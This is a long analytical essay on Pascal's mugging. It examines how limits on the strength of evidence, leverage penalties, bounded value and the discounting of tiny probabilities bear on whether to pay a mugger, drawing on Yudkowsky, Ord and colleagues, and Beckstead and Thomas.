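Almost all of the improbability of being an important early human comes from living on Earth at this time in the first place. Suppose that ten thousand people in history contribute substantially to a project that saves humanity from extinction. For someone among the first 10¹¹ humans, the prior probability of being one of those contributors is one in ten million, or 23 bits of improbability. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who dismisses her chance of mattering because it would make her too special should, by the same reasoning,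 doubt that she is an early human at all.

However, the strength of this evidence depends on how often people have the experience falsely, not just on the megabit per second. For a person to be 99% confident that she is an early human, the rate of such false experiences, φ, must be below about 10⁻⁷¹ among all those future life-centuries. Random hallucination is far too rare to exceed this limit, since a single second of pure noise would match her visual data less than once in 10^300,000 tries, but deliberate copying could exceed it. Yudkowsky considers a future in which people run 10²⁰ simulations of their ancestors for every original life. These simulations would take up only one part in 10⁴⁹ of all future life, yet they would reduce her credence in being an original to one in 10²⁰.

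He accepts this and says the calculation holds only if one takes the world at face value. He adds that the leverage penalty gives no special reason to believe in such simulations, and that even a greatly diluted influence may be large. One chance in 10²⁰ of affecting 10⁸⁰ lives is still 10⁶⁰ lives on average.

The leverage penalty therefore offers little protection against a mugger who makes no supernatural claims. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a quiet pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. His argument doesn't require a faked miracle, such as a burning sky, and the descendant has as much evidence as anyone that he lives early in human history.

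### Counting oneself among the deluded

Many people wrongly believe that the fate of the world depends on them. Someone who seems to have good evidence of her own importance might therefore decide that she is probably one of them. Yudkowsky warns in *Pascal's Muggle* that she can then dismiss all further evidence as a product of her delusion, including any argument that she is not deluded. She can become a Muggle this way even if her prior is one in a million rather than one in a googolplex, if she accepts that prior and then explains away any evidence that could have overcome it.

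As he understands the leverage penalty, her experiences must be at least as rare as the influence she thinks she has, so she still has to account for the deluded by asking how many of them would have her particular evidence. Suppose that one person in a million is as important as she believes herself to be, and one in a thousand is deluded about it. Both groups feel important, so that feeling alone should give her a credence of about 0.1% that she is. Now suppose that she passes a test which important people always pass and deluded people pass one time in a hundred thousand. Deluded people who pass make up only one in a hundred million of the population, so her credence rises to 99%.

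Someone who still gives herself a 0.1% chance after the test has mistaken the general rate of delusion for φ. She is making the same mistake as a reader who rejects every lottery result because newspapers sometimes misprint numbers. But the test has to be one that a delusion could not also corrupt. Thinking the matter over again or imagining what an expert would tell her is not enough, because a deluded person could do the same and feel just as reassured.

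## Whether the limit puts a lower bound on prior probabilities

The man in the alley starts with a tiny prior and concludes that no evidence could convince him. But if he admits that some experience could convince him, and there is a limit to how strong the evidence from any experience can be, then his prior can't be as tiny as he claims.

Let H be the claim and E the evidence an agent imagines seeing. Write P(E|H) for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. Its probability if the claim is false is at least φ. If seeing E would bring her to posterior odds of *k*, then

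prior odds ≥ *k* × φ / P(E|H)

Suppose that φ is one in a trillion and that the evidence is certain to appear if the claim is true. If seeing it would leave her undecided, *k* is 1 and her prior must be at least about one in a trillion. If it would make her 99% confident, *k* is 99 and her prior must be at least about one in ten billion. If a true claim would produce the evidence only one time in a thousand, her prior must be at least about one in a billion for the evidence to leave her even undecided.

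This bound rises as the evidence becomes easier to fake. If someone thinks any competent prankster could set the sky on fire, but would still believe the stranger after seeing it happen, they must have found his story fairly plausible beforehand.

### The mugger's argument from imagined evidence

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger uses this reasoning against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky first agrees that he must put the chance of the mugger saving 3↑↑↑3 people at about one in 3↑↑↑3. They then imagine a scene in which the sky splits open and Yudkowsky hands over the five dollars, says he will have to rethink a lot of things, and asks whether he can pay another twenty and make some more requests.

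The mugger points out that the evidence they imagined could not have favoured his story by more than 10^(10²⁶) to 1. Yudkowsky would have taken the story seriously after seeing that evidence, so he must already give it a probability of at least one in 10^(10²⁶). Multiplying that probability by 3↑↑↑3 lives still gives an unimaginably large number. The mugger's limit is generous to Yudkowsky, because a smaller one would imply a higher prior.

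Yudkowsky could reply that nothing would convince him, which would make him a Muggle. He could accept that his prior is above the bound. Or he could keep the tiny prior for now and plan to revise it if the sky ever opens. He chooses the third option and admits that it is logically incoherent.

If he means only that nothing would convince him of the number of lives, he is less stubborn than he sounds. He could still come to believe in the stranger's powers, so the bound applies to those powers and not to the number.

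The mugger also assumes too much about *k*, because a person can take a story seriously without thinking it as likely as not. He might listen carefully at odds of one to a thousand, which lowers the bound by a factor of a thousand, and with so many lives at stake he might part with five dollars at far longer odds. To get a useful bound, the mugger has to ask what Yudkowsky would believe, not what he would pay. But Yudkowsky says he would decide his tiny prior had been wrong, so his *k* can't be anywhere near as small as one in 3↑↑↑3.

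### Imagining being convinced

The mugger's method is Good's device, which Jaynes used to measure his belief in extrasensory perception. The bound it gives is only as reliable as the agent's forecast of her own reaction. In a forum post called *I need help*, a reader of Jaynes tries to use the device to measure his confidence that Julius Caesar existed. He imagines that the crypts of all the Roman emperors survive in one place and Caesar's is missing. He knows of two monarchs, out of about 350 in their lines, whose bodies had been removed from their graves, so he puts the chance of a missing crypt at 2/350 even if Caesar was real, which gives a factor of 175 against Caesar. He then imagines two reliable Arab historians who never mention Caesar, and finds that he can't put a number on that.

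A commenter on the post warns that people neglect base rates, so they may feel undecided long before they should. Suppose a woman imagines that evidence of a million to one would leave her undecided, when her other beliefs imply that it should take a billion to one. The device would then give a prior a thousand times too high.

Yudkowsky had met a similar problem with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. In *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* (2008), he imagines that the machine has about an even chance of failing each time someone tries to start it. After twenty straight failures, he suspects he would feel a strong impulse to bet on another. If the machine were deadly, he reasons, anyone still alive to watch would have seen it fail every time. Twenty failures would then favour the deadly hypothesis by about a million to one, so his impulse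 to bet suggests that his prior was around one in a million.

A commenter objects that being a bomb does not make a bomb less likely to explode. On that view, a deadly collider would have the same one-in-a-million chance of failing twenty times as a safe one, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the imagined failures reveal nothing about the prior. Inferring a prior from imagined evidence therefore requires the right probabilities for that evidence as well as an honest report of one's reaction to it.

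Yudkowsky's other judgements about the collider conflict too. He would much rather let it run than press a button with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, which suggests that his credence in the collider destroying the world is below one in a million. But he doubts that he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Another commenter shows that this gives him circular preferences. Given a million risks like the collider, he would rather press the button than take one at random, but he would rather take any particular one than press the button.

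### Planning to revise the prior later

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky defends his incoherence by pointing to his limited computing power. Suppose a theorem X follows from axioms that a mathematician accepts, but she doesn't know this and gives X a probability of 50%. She then sees a lemma Y that seems likely to follow from the axioms and clearly implies X, and she gives 90% to X and Y both being true. Her answers conflict, because two statements can't be more probable together than either is alone. But if someone asks her about X again, she will now say 91%, because she has learned more about what her assumptions imply.

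Yudkowsky would treat a burning sky similarly. If he had given a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence favoring it by ten billion to one, Bayes' theorem would raise its probability only to 10⁻⁹⁰. He would instead ask whether the evidence was weaker than it seemed and whether the prior had been a mistake. He writes that an agent with good priors should not meet such misleading evidence until she is ten billion days old. But the mugger has to produce the evidence, because merely describing it doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

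The comparison with the mathematician is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky knows which sight would change his mind and in which direction. The mathematician didn't know which lemma she would see or whether it would count for or against the theorem, so she could not have raised her 50% in advance.

A coherent agent's credence equals the average of the credences she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she is to have them. Suppose Yudkowsky has a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing the sky burn even if the stranger is lying, and would then give the stranger's story a probability of one half. The average is then at least about one in two trillion, vastly more than his current credence of one in 3↑↑↑3. Somebody could exploit the difference with a ticket that pays a dollar if the sky burns and the stranger is honest. Yudkowsky would sell this ticket now for practically nothing. If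 the sky burned, he would pay up to fifty cents to get it back. If it didn't, the ticket would be worthless. He can therefore lose fifty cents but can gain only the tiny amount he sold the ticket for.

This would probably not embarrass him. In *When Not To Use Probabilities* (2008), he writes that humans are open to such losses because they can't do all the calculations needed to avoid them. He compares forcing one's probabilities to be consistent to scribbling on two conflicting maps until they match. That is a good reason not to change whichever number is easiest to change, but it gives him little reason to keep treating the tiny prior as his real credence. If he expects that a burning sky would show him he had miscalculated, he already thinks he may have miscalculated, and he can give that possibility some probability now.

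His policy is a reasonable way to handle mistakes he can't foresee. He would build the same policy into an AI, though he concedes that the rule is "formally a tad underspecified".

Another defence of late revision is that nobody can list every possibility in advance. In *good if make prior after data instead of before*, the blogger dynomight starts with a 50% prior that there are aliens on Earth. Odd sightings are hard to explain without aliens, and the lack of clear photographs is hard to explain with them, so he treats the evidence as equally probable either way. The posterior is then still 50%, which he finds absurd.

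He then divides the two possibilities into four:

| Possibility | Prior | Fits the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people rarely imagine evidence of them | 41% | No |
| No aliens, and people often imagine evidence of them | 9% | Yes |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 49% | No |
| Aliens who allow only blurry videos | 1% | Yes |

The credence in aliens drops to 10%. He would never have thought of these categories before seeing the evidence.

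A commenter replies that an agent who chooses her prior this way is no longer protected from bets she is sure to lose, and can count the same data twice. The commenter suggests using part of the data to choose the categories and the rest to test them. The example has a more basic limitation when applied to the man in the alley, because the total prior for aliens is 50% in both versions and dynomight has corrected only how well the hypothesis explains the evidence. Replacing a prior of one in 3↑↑↑3 with one in a thousand after seeing the sky is much more drastic.

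### Doubt about one's own arguments

A person might also reject tiny priors because she makes mistakes. In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky writes that being 99.99% confident means being able to make ten thousand independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks people might manage this for statements like "2 + 2 = 4" but not for ones like "53 is a prime number". Confidence of 99.9999% would require a million statements, which would take about a year at one every twenty seconds, sixteen hours a day. He says a trillion would take a hundred lifetimes, but at the same rate they would take about 950,000 years, or more than ten thousand lifetimes, so his figure seems to be a mistake.

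Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, applies this kind of doubt to arguments. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, Alexander would be much less confident than that, because programmers and political scientists make serious mistakes more than one time in a billion. If an agent is only 99% sure that an argument is sound, the argument can lower her credence in a claim by at most a factor of about a hundred, however small a probability it gives the claim.

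Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the same idea into a formula. Let X be a catastrophe and A the proposition that a safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

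A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for an earlier collider, which used about thirty steps to estimate one risk at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of failing. Five years after that collider started running, two other researchers noticed that its safety case didn't account for a selection effect, since people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

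The hardest number to estimate is P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In *When Not To Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky objects to a conference speaker who put both unknowns at one in a thousand for the Large Hadron Collider. He thinks that invented figures like these seem more authoritative than they are, and that no further physics paper could remove this kind of doubt. Ord and colleagues reply to a similar objection that a second, independent argument can make the doubt much smaller, though never zero. Yudkowsky's complaint about the numbers is harder to answer. Most mistakes in a paper about black holes would not make black holes dangerous, so a flawed safety argument does not by itself justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

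This also shows why fallibility doesn't create a minimum credence. Distrusting an argument moves an agent back towards the credence she would have had without it, which may be extremely low. Alexander makes an exception for lotteries for this reason. Bob has one chance in a billion of winning a lottery with a billion players. If the lottery is rigged, it is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so doubts about its fairness don't change his chances.

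The formula causes more trouble for the man in the alley, because his tiny prior comes from an argument, the leverage penalty. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and that without the penalty he would give the stranger's promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. His overall prior is then about 10⁻¹⁰², and he needs about 339 bits of evidence to reach even odds, not a googol. To keep his prior at one in a googolplex, he has to be almost infinitely sure of the penalty. He could answer that the penalty is a rule for assigning priors, not a factual claim that might be false, but he would still need a reason to be so certain that it is the right rule.

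### The case for greater certainty

In *Advancing Certainty*, komponisto argues that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect. He thinks imagining someone making a million statements is misleading because it suggests a tired speaker who is bound to make mistakes. He prefers to imagine programming one's model of the world into a computer, feeding it the evidence from thousands of criminal trials, and checking how many of its verdicts are wrong. He also argues that people should identify scientists' past mistakes and stop making them, after which the old failures are weaker evidence against new predictions. In his view, anyone who still thinks a calculated probability is too extreme needs a better reason than vague unease.

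The computer doesn't get tired, but one mistake in its program could make thousands of verdicts wrong together. People also can't correct mistakes they haven't discovered. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Ord and colleagues use him as an example of a failure of theory, because nobody at the time knew about radioactive decay. He could have checked his work many times without finding the problem.

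Komponisto is right that past errors should count only as far as they resemble the errors a new argument might contain. But even someone who mostly agrees with him should give up some extreme probabilities. Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own paper and suppose a 90% chance that people should simply accept a report's figure of one in a billion. If there is a 10% chance that one in a million is the better figure, the overall probability is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

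### Too many claims for a fixed minimum

A stricter rule would give every claim a minimum probability, ε. As with the sequences of a hundred coin flips, this rule fails when more than 1/ε claims are mutually exclusive. The problem came up in the comments on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, after someone suggested a one-in-a-thousand chance that a small minority of scientists was right about the collider. If 1,001 mutually exclusive minority views each got that same chance, the total would exceed 1.

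Another commenter shows that a million very safe statements are easy to find. Given a file of random bits, someone can state that the first twenty are not one particular pattern, that the next twenty are not another, and so on. Each statement has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being false, so a million of them should contain about one mistake. Fallible people can therefore be extremely confident that an arbitrary possibility is false. Yudkowsky adds, in his reply to the mugger, that a hypothesis must meet some condition before he needs to worry that he has been overconfident in rejecting it.

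The bound from imagined evidence doesn't have this problem. Suppose that several claims exclude one another, that each would certainly produce its own body of evidence, and that no two of these bodies of evidence could appear together. For each body of evidence to leave the agent undecided, the prior of its claim must be at least the probability that the evidence appears and the claim is false. Since at most one body of evidence can appear, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and so do the minimum priors they set.

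If a newspaper misprints one winning number in a thousand and the lottery has a million tickets, the chance that it falsely reports any particular number is about one in a billion. For readers to think any reported number at least as likely to be right as wrong, each ticket needs a prior probability of about one in a billion, which adds up to one in a thousand across all the tickets. With a trillion tickets, each needs a prior of only about one in a quadrillion, and the total is the same. A fixed minimum of one in a billion would give those trillion tickets a total probability of 1,000, but a total probability can't exceed 1.

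The bounds can still conflict if the agent requires too much confidence after every possible report. For every possible report to make her 99.9% confident, each of the million tickets needs a prior of one in a million, and those priors already sum to one. So she can't plan to be more than 99.9% confident in whatever number the paper prints.

Yudkowsky therefore can't reject a higher prior for the stranger's promise just because there are too many similar claims. Seeing a burning sky while hearing one number of lives promised is different evidence from seeing it while hearing another. Suppose the chance of seeing a faked burning sky is one in a billion, and one faker in a thousand would promise to save a googolplex of lives. If an agent would be undecided about the promise after seeing the sky burn, her prior must be at least about one in a trillion. If she instead uses the leverage penalty,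 her prior is about one in a googolplex, and she should still be almost certain that the stranger is lying. Both positions are coherent, so choosing between them requires a reason for the prior other than the limit on evidence.

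## Whether to act on a claim one cannot come to believe

The man in the alley keeps his five dollars because he is sure that the stranger is lying. He may be right to believe that, but his belief doesn't settle whether he should pay. A homeowner buys fire insurance even though she is almost certain that her house won't burn down. On the usual account of rational choice, she calculates the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. A credence far too small to count as belief can still dominate that total if enough lives are at stake.

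### Why the number of lives cancels

With the leverage penalty's prior of about 1/N, and as long as the credence stays small, the expected number of people saved is

N × 1/N × Bayes factor = Bayes factor ≤ 1/φ

The number of people drops out. More exactly, the credence is at most 1/(1 + Nφ), so the expected number saved is at most N/(1 + Nφ). If φ is one in a billion, the limits are:

| People the stranger promises to save (N) | Highest credence | Highest expected number saved |
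|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 99.9% | 999,000 |
| 10⁹ | 50% | 500 million |
| 10¹² | 0.1% | 999 million |
| A googolplex | A billion in a googolplex | 1 billion |

Once N is well above 1/φ, a bigger promise lowers the credence as fast as it raises the stakes, so the expected benefit of acting stays near its maximum even as the claim becomes impossible to believe.

In a second version of the alley scene in *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars and opens the sky, and the man pays. He still thinks the chance that the stranger is honest is so small that "God couldn't find it with an electron microscope". But he takes the sight to favour the stranger's claim by at least a billion to one, which raises his credence from 1/3↑↑↑3 to at least 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected gain of at least a billion lives for his five dollars. An offer of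 3↑↑↑4 lives with the same evidence would have been worth exactly as much to him.

This policy is attractive because the man ignores boasts, which the stranger can make effortlessly, and responds to evidence in proportion to its strength. Yudkowsky thinks the policy is less stupid than refusing to react to a hole in the sky.

The leverage penalty alone is too generous before there is any evidence, however, because it makes every such offer worth one expected life. Yudkowsky imagines a man who haggles the price down to a penny in return for saving only 3↑↑↑3/500 people. The smaller promise is 500 times more probable, so the man still expects to save one life and leaves happy with the deal. This is one reason Yudkowsky also wants a complexity penalty.

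The second penalty, for complexity, changes the result more than the dialogue suggests. If it is set at 10⁻¹⁸, Yudkowsky's upper limit on the probability that a random person is a Matrix Lord, the burning sky raises the expected benefit of paying only from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁹ of a life. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, the same five dollars would save a thousandth of a life there. The man should then refuse to pay even after the miracle, and should pay only if the evidence has a Bayes factor of at least 10¹⁵.

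The fabrication floor determines whether anyone could give him such evidence. If hoaxes and hallucinations keep φ above 10⁻¹⁵, he should never pay. If he could rule them out, he would still have to consider a Matrix Lord who breaks promises. Such a being is about as probable as an honest one is before the leverage penalty, so φ for the promise would be about 10⁻¹⁸. Then only evidence of the stranger's honesty, and no display of power, could make the offer worth more than about one life.

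### What paying commits the man to

Yudkowsky calls his own reasoning "a bit suspicious" and says he feels nervous about a man who hands over money while claiming that the probability that it will do any good is 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. The low price makes the policy look more harmless than it is. If paying is worth a billion expected lives, the man should also be willing to sacrifice his own life, or the lives of a million strangers, while still being sure that this will save nobody.

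His actions also fit oddly with his beliefs. If someone offered him a bet, in ordinary money, on whether the 3↑↑↑3 people exist and will be saved, he would not stake a penny on it against all the money in the world, because no sum of money is large enough to make up for so small a probability. Yet he has just given five dollars for those people's sake. This is consistent if the value of lives adds up without limit and the value of money does not, but few people would say they value lives and money that way.

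A simpler argument for paying only after the miracle is that a man who pays anyone with a good story will attract swindlers. Waiting for a miracle deters them, because faking one would cost far more than the five dollars they stand to gain, and anyone who can really tear open the sky has no need to trick him out of five dollars. The argument therefore depends on the cost of fabrication as well as its probability. It works only for small payments, since a swindler might well stage an expensive miracle to get a fortune. It also assumes that the harm done by encouraging swindlers is comparable to the good at stake, and without some penalty on large promises, 3↑↑↑3 lives would outweigh any such harm.

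An agent who accepts the leverage penalty may have a better use for the five dollars anyway. Under that penalty, the expected benefit of an action depends on how strong her evidence is that she is in a position to do it. On Yudkowsky's figures, seeing an ordinary room favours being an early human by about 10⁶⁹ to one. Suppose that five dollars could improve humanity's chance of a future with 10⁸⁰ lives by one part in 10³⁰, and that there is only one chance in 10²⁰ that she isn't in a simulation. The expected benefit is still 10³⁰ lives, far more than the billion in the burning-sky case. These inputs are guesses, but paying the stranger would have the lower expected benefit over a very wide range of them.

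### If the prior does not shrink

Without a leverage penalty, the expected benefit has no maximum. If the agent's prior for the stranger's promise never falls below some positive value *p*, the expected benefit is at least *p*N lives, and the stranger can make this as large as he likes by raising N.

Without the leverage penalty, the limit on evidence works in the stranger's favour. If an agent's willingness to be convinced commits her to a prior of at least one in a trillion, his promise to save 10¹⁵ people is worth at least 1,000 lives in expectation before she has seen any evidence, and a promise to save a googolplex is worth at least a googolplex divided by a trillion. A higher φ raises the lowest prior she can consistently hold, and so raises the price he can demand, whereas with the penalty it lowers the most she should pay.

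The stranger will still succeed if her prior falls more slowly than 1/N as the number of lives promised, N, grows. A faker can say "3↑↑↑4" about as easily as "3↑↑↑3", so the lower bound on her prior hardly changes between the two promises, while the number of lives grows enormously.

Some people reply that the stranger might just as easily kill 3↑↑↑3 people if he gets the money, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky answers that nothing guarantees an exact balance. Suppose that each possibility has a probability of about one in a trillion, and that the stranger's promise to save people makes saving them more likely than killing them by one part in a billion. The difference in probability is one in 10²¹, which still gives an expected gain of a googolplex divided by 10²¹ lives.

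### The devil's tickets

Doubts about the stranger's honesty make it hard to tell whether the problem lies in the evidence or in how expected value treats tiny probabilities. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023) remove the doubts about evidence in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* by stating the probabilities outright.

God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that has a 0.999 probability of working. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the ticket's chance of working by only 0.1%. After 693 exchanges, that chance is about one half. She dies that night after 50,000 exchanges, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

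Every exchange looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. The paradox leaves three options. A *timid* agent refuses at least one exchange, because there is some payoff for which no finite increase in size would make her accept even a slight drop in probability. A *reckless* agent accepts every exchange, and would give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. The third option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

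Beckstead and Thomas suggest that doubts about evidence may partly explain why reckless choices seem so wrong. When the stakes are enormous and the probabilities tiny, people naturally wonder whether someone is tricking them or they are hallucinating. If the woman's trust in the devil falls tenfold whenever he promises ten times as many years, each exchange slightly lowers the expected number of years, and she should refuse the first one. If she instead distrusts all his tickets equally, her distrust lowers their value by the same factor, so it matters only when she trades God's ticket for his first one.

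The possibility of fabrication can therefore keep the paradox from arising in practice, but it can't resolve it, because someone who trusts the devil completely still has to choose.

The man who pays in proportion to the evidence is reckless in this sense, and his policy conflicts with some very plausible principles. One example involves the St Petersburg gamble, which yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible outcome adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every outcome is finite. If he holds one such gamble and can swap it for a second, independent one, he will want to swap after seeing the first one's result, whatever it is, even though neither gamble was better beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless agents face a version of this problem even if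 they don't use expected values.

They also argue that a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They imagine a civilization that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If its members were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building an excellent but finite society, and would keep looking even as they grew more confident of failing. The leverage penalty does not clearly prevent this, since 1/N is not defined for an infinite N. An agent can assign a prior of zero to promises of infinite payoffs, but then no evidence could change her mind, even if φ had no floor.

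### Putting a limit on value

An agent can avoid all this by giving value an upper bound, so that additional lives eventually add almost nothing to it. Such a bound explains why someone might refuse the stranger without claiming to be almost infinitely sure that he is lying. It also fits many people's preferences in other cases. Few would trade a vast, happy civilization for a 10% chance of one a hundred times larger and a 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has ten times the expected population.

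Suppose no outcome can be worth more than saving a trillion lives, and the agent gives the stranger's promise a prior of 10⁻¹⁸ with no leverage penalty. Before the miracle, his offer is worth at most a millionth of a life. If the miracle provides evidence with a Bayes factor of a billion, the offer can then be worth up to 1,000 lives. If five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, she should refuse before the miracle and pay after it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky says he would do.

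Her initial refusal depends on the bound on value, not on the fabrication floor, which limits how much the offer can be worth after the best possible evidence. But that bound has to be low. If it were 10³⁰ lives, the offer would be worth up to a trillion lives before the stranger had shown her any evidence. With the same prior and price, she can refuse an unsupported promise of any size only if the bound is below 10¹⁵ lives. She must then value a future of 10⁸⁰ lives little more than one of 10¹⁵, even though people can take the larger future seriously without a miracle.

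*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent whose pleasure has an upper limit might reach it after a million years and then sit still until it starved, because nothing could make it better off. This objection applies only if value stops rising at some point. If value keeps rising toward the limit by ever smaller amounts, the agent always has some reason to continue. The essay's other objection is harder to avoid. Nobody knows where to put the limit, and a limit that suits an agent now may not suit it after its abilities or lifespan increase.

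Beckstead and Thomas raise further difficulties. If value has an upper bound, the importance of helping people here can depend on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies that nobody here can affect. The agent would also become extremely cautious about pursuing large goods. If a fair coin toss paid 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, she might refuse to add one second of misery to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years.

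In one of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of a long and happy past, but can't completely rule out that an earlier generation falsified them to hide its horrors. Further improvements count a great deal if the records are false, but hardly count if they are genuine, because the world is then already close to the upper bound.

Suppose that the chance of falsified records is one in a million, and that helping someone counts at full value if the records are false but only 10⁻¹⁵ as much if they are genuine. Helping a thousand people only if the records are false is then worth 0.001 units, while helping ten billion people if the records are genuine is worth about 0.00001. The bound was supposed to stop the agent from acting on improbable stories, but here it means she should choose the first option, which will almost certainly help nobody because the records are almost certainly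 genuine.

The limit on value must also apply to bad outcomes, since Yudkowsky's original mugger made a threat. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes the reckless view of threats, on which, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. An agent who denies this by bounding value has to say that additional suffering eventually makes almost no difference. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

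### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another option is to leave value unlimited but treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever is at stake, as Monton (2019) advocates in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that people who maximize expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". The woman with the devil's last ticket is an extreme example. He calls the policy Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested something similar in 1714.

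The agent has to update her credences before she rounds any of them down to zero. If she treated one chance in a million as zero from the start, she could never learn from a newspaper which of a million lottery tickets had won. Even after updating, she can't safely ignore every improbable outcome, because in a fair lottery with a million tickets every result is improbable and one of them must occur.

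*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit someone who ignores probabilities of 1/20 or less. A friend offers him a penny whenever a twenty-sided die shows 1 to 19, in return for everything he owns if it shows 20. He ignores the chance of a 20, so he accepts each roll. Over twenty rolls, he has a 64% chance of losing everything, and over a hundred rolls, more than 99%. He could avoid this by considering all the rolls together, but then he needs a rule for deciding which choices to group.

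Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. The agent ignores the best outcomes if her total chance of getting any of them is below the threshold, and treats the worst outcomes the same way, except when she needs to break a tie. She can now deal sensibly with lotteries because she no longer discards each result separately. But a chance just below the threshold of saving 10⁸⁰ lives becomes no better than a chance just above it of saving one life. And if the threshold is one in 100,000, a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 can still justify giving up any certain good for a large enough prize.

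Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads either to reckless choices like those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

The chance of fabrication can keep a claim below such a threshold permanently. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million, and φ for a certain claim can't fall below one in a trillion. If her prior is below 10⁻¹⁸, even the best evidence won't raise the claim's probability enough for her to act on it. With a leverage penalty, this would include every offer to save more than 10¹⁸ people. She would reject such an offer whatever the evidence, as a Muggle would, even if her prior were far higher than one in a googolplex.

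The fabrication floor doesn't explain why she should ignore those probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* holds that there are sometimes good reasons to round very small probabilities down to zero. But poor evidence for a small number can be a reason to raise it as well as to lower it. If an agent's best estimate is one in 10¹⁵, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that the correct figure is one in 10¹², her overall credence must be at least one in 10¹⁴, which is ten times her best estimate. Doubt about the number is therefore not enough to justify rounding it down, and she needs a separate reason to disregard it.

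### Refusing to believe and refusing to pay

The man who keeps his money does so because he refuses to believe the stranger, whatever the stranger shows him, and he relies on none of these policies. His position requires the fabrication floor, because if φ could fall without limit, good enough evidence would overcome any prior above zero.

But the floor doesn't justify keeping the five dollars. Hanson's counting argument supports a prior of about 1/N, which cancels the number of lives promised and leaves an expected benefit of up to 1/φ lives after the miracle. For a large enough promise to be worth almost nothing at that point, the prior has to fall faster than 1/N. If it were 1/N², the expected benefit would be at most 1/(Nφ) lives. With φ at one in a billion, an offer to save 10¹⁵ people would then be worth at most a millionth of a life.

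The man would need a reason for this steeper penalty other than not wanting to pay, and the counting argument doesn't provide one. He can better defend his refusal by combining the ordinary leverage penalty with a complexity penalty and a fairly high fabrication floor, as in the case where hoaxes keep φ above 10⁻¹⁵. That defence depends on numbers he can only guess, and it would fail if someone found a simpler story or evidence that was harder to fake.

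He may not know which of these policies is right, but his uncertainty doesn't lead to a moderate policy. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent who divides her credence among several theories of value and applies expected utility theory to that uncertainty too. If she also follows the theories whenever they agree, her overall utility must be a weighted sum of the utilities they assign. If even one theory's utilities have no upper limit, neither does the sum, however little weight she gives that theory. A man who is 99.9% confident that value is bounded would therefore still be reckless, and would hand over his five dollars for a large enough promise. He could avoid this by acting only on the theory he finds most credible, but he would then have to ignore the others, even when they are almost as credible and much more is at stake.

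## Relying on evidence that is very hard to forge

The man in the alley can defend keeping his five dollars only until somebody shows him evidence that is much harder to fake than a burning sky. The least reliable step between the fact and the observer largely determines how strong evidence is, because φ includes failures at every step. This applies even to DNA matches and digital signatures, which seem hard enough to fake. An unrelated person may have only one chance in a billion of sharing a given DNA profile, but the blood also has to reach the right test tube. Someone who tries to guess a digital signature may have less than one chance in 10³⁸ of succeeding, but the signer also has to keep a key secret.

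### DNA matches and laboratory error

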